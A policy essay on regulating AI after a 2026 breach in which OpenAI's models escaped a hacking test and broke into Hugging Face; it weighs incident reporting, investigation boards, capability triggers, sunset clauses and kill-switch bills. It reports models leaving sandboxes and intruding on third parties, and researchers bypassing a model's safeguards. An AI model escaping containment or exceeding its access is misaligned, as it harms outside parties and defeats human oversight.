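In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports and Encode AI, made much of this argument in a letter to the US Senate. They warned that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and might even threaten human survival. They asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. They relied partly on the summer's incidents, which is in some tension with the second premise. If small incidents are a poor guide to catastrophe, we cannot learn much about one from the Hugging Face breach. A supporter could reply that the breach showed that developers can lose control of their models, even if the next loss of control takes a different form.

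### How well the premises hold up

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, challenge the first premise. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on what models can do. If they are right, most failures should develop slowly enough for institutions to respond. They also call resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise argues for adapting society to advanced AI as well as controlling what models can do. A hospital that can work from paper records for a week will suffer less from an attack, whichever model carries it out. Resilience therefore has a big advantage over most rules, because it doesn't require anyone to predict the failure correctly.

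The evidence on how slowly organisations adopt AI is mixed. An earlier essay by two of the same writers, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), argued that fields where safety matters lag decades behind the latest methods. One of its examples was a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), however, warns that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States and that safeguards are not keeping up. Slow adoption is also little protection against an attack from outside, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

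History supports the second premise more than the anticipation view suggests. Large accidents often follow smaller ones with the same cause, and the American drug law of 1938 helped against thalidomide even though that drug was chemically unrelated to the poisonous elixir that prompted the law. But warnings are much easier to recognise after a disaster than before it. A modest version of the premise still holds. Small incidents can expose weak safeguards, but they are a poor guide to how bad the worst failure could be. This limit matters most if rare events cause most of the harm, as in the Pareto model with a low exponent.

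The third premise is roughly right about statutes. South Korea was fast when it rewrote its deepfake law in 2024, and it still needed about five weeks. Officials can act sooner if they already have a suitable power, but lawmakers must have passed that power beforehand, so this objection supports preparation.

The Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, describes an "evidence dilemma": because AI changes so quickly, acting early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave society exposed. Britain's list of banned dogs is a hasty rule that has lasted a long time. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by letting companies design their own precautions but requiring them to disclose evidence that officials can check.

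The dilemma is more serious for some rules than for others. A detailed standard for containing models could be obsolete within a year, but a duty to report a model's escape to the government, or a power to order an emergency halt, depends much less on how the technology develops. The case for acting early is therefore strongest for rules that give officials information and limited emergency powers.

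### Confidential reporting

In American aviation, a pilot who makes a mistake can report it to NASA, which cannot punish anyone. Pilots who report promptly get limited immunity for unintended violations. Their identities and individual reports stay confidential, but the lessons are public. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, describes using the system after he clipped the edge of controlled airspace. Another radio call had drowned out the words that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear". Nothing bad happened, but the same confusion could have killed someone on a busier day.

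A paper for ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, counts more than 350,000 reports in the EU's central database in 2024. People will therefore report to a system that does not aim to punish them, but the count does not measure how many accidents the reports prevented. *Motivations for Incident Reporting*, a chapter from the University of Glasgow, points out that many submissions repeat hazards that operators already understand but find hard to avoid. The money spent on reporting might do more good if it paid for safety improvements.

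The midair collision near Washington's Reagan National Airport on 29 January 2025 shows a worse failure, in which people had reported the danger but nobody had the job of acting on the reports. An army helicopter hit an airliner, and all 67 people on the two aircraft died. FlightGlobal reported that investigators then found 15,214 "close-proximity events" between helicopters and commercial aircraft near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024. In 85 of them the aircraft came extremely close, according to Flying. The data came from a voluntary reporting system that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have consulted at any time. Insurance Journal's *Close Calls at National Airport Raised Questions. Why Were No Changes Made?* (2025) found that Congress had added ten daily flights at the airport in 2024, apparently without knowing about the near misses.

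A group of more than 100 technology companies and other organisations wants a similar system for AI. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), published on 4 August, cites NASA's scheme as a model for a "Shared AI Findings Exchange" that would collect reports of incidents and near misses in confidence. Under the draft, members would warn customers of a credible data exposure within 72 hours, report an incident to the exchange within four business days, and publish a preliminary report within 30 days unless security, legal or investigative reasons prevented it (Cybersecurity Dive). Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because when an agent probes a boundary and fails, the event "never gets published".

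OpenAI and Anthropic do not belong to the alliance behind the draft, so the exchange could miss the kind of incident that inspired it. Unlike the aviation system, SAFE has no public body in NASA's role and cannot offer immunity. A reader who commented on Accascina's article doubted that legislators would give AI companies immunity after a summer of escapes. The reader also noted that air traffic controllers can see a plane in the wrong place without a report, whereas outsiders usually cannot see inside an AI company's tests.

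A sensible design would combine a legal duty to report serious events with a confidential channel for less serious ones. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examined nine cases from safety-critical industries and treats mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels as separate parts of a system. Unauthorised access to a third party's computers would fall under the legal duty. The milder OpenAI case, in which a model left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, would suit the confidential channel. Any immunity should cover honest reports of minor failures and leave victims free to sue.

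### Independent investigation

A reporting system collects many short accounts, while an investigator looks closely at one event. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is separate from the aviation regulator, the FAA, so it can criticise the FAA as well as the airline. Six weeks after the Washington collision, the NTSB published a preliminary report and urged the FAA to close part of a helicopter route whenever a particular runway was in use. A year after the crash, it approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the FAA's route design let helicopters fly directly beneath airliners coming in to land, and the FAA had failed to act on warnings from local controllers.

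The NTSB cannot make anyone follow its advice. Ryan (2026) reported in *NTSB* that the board found 11 of the FAA's 33 responses "unacceptable". One dispute concerned equipment that, in simulations, would have alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before impact. Investigators can also struggle to get information. According to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, the FAA's air traffic arm declined to provide some detailed safety data.

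AI has no equivalent body in the United States. METR and Redwood Research investigated the July breach with OpenAI's permission and within limits OpenAI set. In November 2026 members of both parties proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board amid series of tech outages*). An earlier US government board, the Cyber Safety Review Board, began in 2022 and strongly criticised Microsoft's security after a Chinese intrusion. It relied on an executive order and could not compel companies to give evidence. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025, in the middle of an investigation. A board created by statute would be harder to abolish, and it should have a legal right to a company's logs.

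### Duties that start at a stated capability

Most frontier AI laws apply based on how much computing power a company used to train a model. This is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger, since better methods can produce a more capable model with the same computing power. A capability trigger instead bases a developer's duties on what its model can do. For example, a developer might have to isolate its model more strongly and get an outside audit once the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. Legislators could pass such a rule early without burdening anyone until the danger was closer.

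The EU AI Act partly uses a model's capabilities as a trigger for stricter rules. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes a model has these if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can designate other models. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their own capability thresholds but lets them choose where to set them. Companies have the most practical experience with such triggers. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards for its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction. This shows that a trigger can work even when it is unclear whether a model has reached the threshold, provided doubt counts as a reason for caution. But Anthropic wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged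 the result itself.

A legal trigger based on a model's capabilities could fail because the test misses an ability that users later discover, or because a company avoids tests that would bring new duties. Both problems are hard to solve without outside testers. In the July breach, OpenAI's models escaped during a test of their hacking ability, so a duty that began only after a model had passed such a test would have started too late. Containment duties have to begin before the test, based on computing power or on the abilities of the previous model. A capability trigger works better for later decisions, such as whether the company may release the model.

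### Review duties and delegated powers

A duty to review a law makes officials reconsider it on a fixed date, even if no incident has prompted them to. The EU AI Act and SB 53 both require yearly reviews.

The EU's record so far is not encouraging, since the Commission's review under Article 112 was late and the ban on nudification tools was added to the Act through the omnibus bill rather than through the review. California's first review is not yet due, but it does not have to cover the law's definition of a critical safety incident, even though that definition caused the trouble in July. SB 53 also requires an anonymised yearly summary of reported incidents from 2027. That summary could omit the OpenAI breach, the most important event of the law's first year, because the state decided that OpenAI did not have to report it.

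A late review normally has no consequence for anyone. Legislators could change this by making a temporary rule take effect if officials miss the deadline, or at least requiring a minister or agency head to explain the delay in public. They should also require the review to cover reporting thresholds, since those determine what evidence the next review will have.

Delegated powers can be faster, but governments may not use them, as Britain's unused power over chatbots shows. When they do, the effects can reach people the action was not meant to cover. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to find security flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them. The controls covered only foreign nationals,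 but Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls later that month.

The power worked quickly, but it was a trade power, and its terms did not fit the safety problem officials were using it for. A power written for safety problems could let officials restrict one dangerous function, require them to publish their reasons, and expire after a few weeks unless a court or legislature extended it. In September, Senate negotiators were considering a power to block unsafe models, along with a duty of care for AI companies, but their draft would also override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If federal officials then did not use the power, states would have lost their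 own means of acting.

### Sunset clauses

In financial regulation, the American law professor Roberta Romano made the best-known case for sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In *Regulating in the Dark* (2012), Romano argued that legislators have to act after a crisis before anyone understands its causes, so they adopt proposals that already exist. The resulting statutes are hard to repeal. Her earlier study of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, found that existing research gave little support to the act's main corporate governance rules. She therefore wanted crisis laws to expire after several years unless Congress reviewed the evidence and passed them again.

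John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, replied in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that a sunset clause would favour the banks. Investors are numerous and poorly organised, and they have influence only while a crisis is fresh, whereas banks always have it. The vote on renewing the law would come when the public had lost interest but the banks were still lobbying. By this reasoning, an imperfect law that lasts is better than a good one that industry can wait out.

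The USA Patriot Act suggests that expiry dates do not guarantee serious reconsideration either. Congress set 16 of the Act's surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, but made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and renewed the other two several times before they lapsed in 2020. The security agencies, the powerful interest in this case, wanted to keep the law. Expiry seems to favour whichever side is better organised at the time, which supports Coffee's diagnosis more than Romano's remedy.

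Romano's point about ignorance is at least as strong for AI as it was for finance. Coffee's point is strong too, since Colorado weakened its AI law under industry pressure even though the law had no sunset clause. Rules against rare disasters are also hard to evaluate. If five years pass without a catastrophe, that alone does not show whether the rule worked or was never necessary. Sunset clauses therefore suit narrow technical requirements, which go out of date quickly and whose effects a reviewer can observe. Reporting duties and emergency powers should have compulsory reviews but stay in force during them.

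### Plans and bills drafted in advance

A government can also write its response before an incident. A response plan names the officials who take charge, the evidence they must preserve and the people they must warn. A draft bill gives legislators a text to adapt, so they may not have to rely on whatever proposal is available at the time.

British officials drafted a pandemic bill after a 2016 exercise that simulated a severe flu outbreak, and the government used the draft as a basis for the Coronavirus Act 2020. Parliament passed the Act within a week of its introduction, with a two-year limit on most of its provisions and regular votes on keeping them. Preparing the draft saved time. But the planners had expected flu, and ministers imposed England's first national lockdown mainly under a more general power in a 1984 public health law, which proved more useful than much of the bill.

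The US "kill switch" bill came even faster. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, so much of the text or the idea probably existed beforehand. The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down, with penalties of up to $2 million a day. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in some emergencies, including a loss of control, and a company that disobeyed could pay up to $20 million a day. The federal cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the bill covers, which avoids fixing technical details too early but postpones the most difficult decisions.

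Congress had not passed the bill by early December. A prepared text shortens drafting, but drafting is often not the slowest part of lawmaking. It can also introduce the distortions that the occasion view describes, because the drafters choose the remedy before anyone knows the problem. Publishing drafts and revising them after exercises would reduce that risk.

### One escape from a test

Suppose a model gets into another organisation's computers while its developer is testing it internally. Nobody is hurt, and the developer discovers the intrusion the same day. The table shows what each tool would probably produce if it were already in force and people used it as intended. Reporting times are based on SAFE's draft deadlines, and investigation times on the NTSB's pace.

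| Tool | After a day | After a month | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential reporting | Perhaps nothing yet | A report to the exchange and a preliminary public account | Patterns across companies, and tests that others can reuse |
| Independent investigation | Investigators secure the logs | Basic facts, with a preliminary report due soon | Findings on the cause, and recommendations that others may reject |
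| Capability trigger | Stronger containment, if the model had already crossed the threshold | New tests of what the model can do | A better test or a corrected threshold |
| Review duty | Nothing | Nothing, unless a review is due | Recommendations to the legislature |
| Delegated power | A temporary order, if officials know of the event | A narrower order, or none | Permanent regulations, if officials write them |
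| Sunset clause | Nothing | Nothing | Evidence for the next renewal vote |
| Response plan and draft bill | Named officials warn the victim and possible further targets | An adapted bill before the legislature | A new law, or a stalled bill |

On the first day after an incident, almost everything depends on whether officials find out. They would not learn in time through a voluntary exchange with a four-day deadline, so an emergency power needs its own duty to report a continuing intrusion immediately. After a month, the main gain is a reliable account from someone other than the developer. New law comes last, and even after a year there may be only recommendations.

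The events of July 2026 became public partly by luck, because Hugging Face noticed the attack itself. METR and Redwood published their findings about as fast as the NTSB published its preliminary report on the Washington collision, but they lacked the NTSB's right to set the scope of its investigation. If the victim had been a small firm that never detected the intrusion, most of the tools in the table would have gone unused unless OpenAI had disclosed it.

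### Whether small incidents make people readier

On 19 November, 26 members of the US House of Representatives, seven of them Republicans, founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus and cited the breach as one of their reasons. They plan to bring developers, independent experts and officials together quickly to brief lawmakers after future incidents, according to Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*. This is practical preparation, since legislators who already understand basic technical terms such as "sandbox" will lose less time in an emergency.

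However, LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that people close to the Senate negotiations said a researcher's resignation from Anthropic was the main motive for that bill. One insider's warning may have influenced senators more than several actual intrusions did. The caucus has also only promised to respond quickly, and has not yet had to do so.

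Aviation provides better evidence for the opposite effect. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told Congress that controllers near Washington often relied on helicopter pilots to see and avoid other aircraft. Because this had "repeatedly worked as expected", busy controllers found it harder to notice when it was going wrong. The FAA reacted similarly to thousands of close encounters that ended safely. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that, before the Challenger disaster of 1986, NASA engineers had similarly come to accept damage to the shuttle's rocket seals because earlier flights had survived it.

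These studies are about professionals who saw the same warning many times, whereas AI agent incidents have been in the news for only a few months. But companies are now disclosing them in batches, and each one that does little damage makes the next easier to dismiss. What people had to do after an incident may explain the difference between the caucus and the FAA better than how many incidents they saw. Nobody was obliged to act on the 15,214 events near Reagan National. When someone has to investigate a near miss and reply in public, the result is a changed procedure or at least a written refusal.
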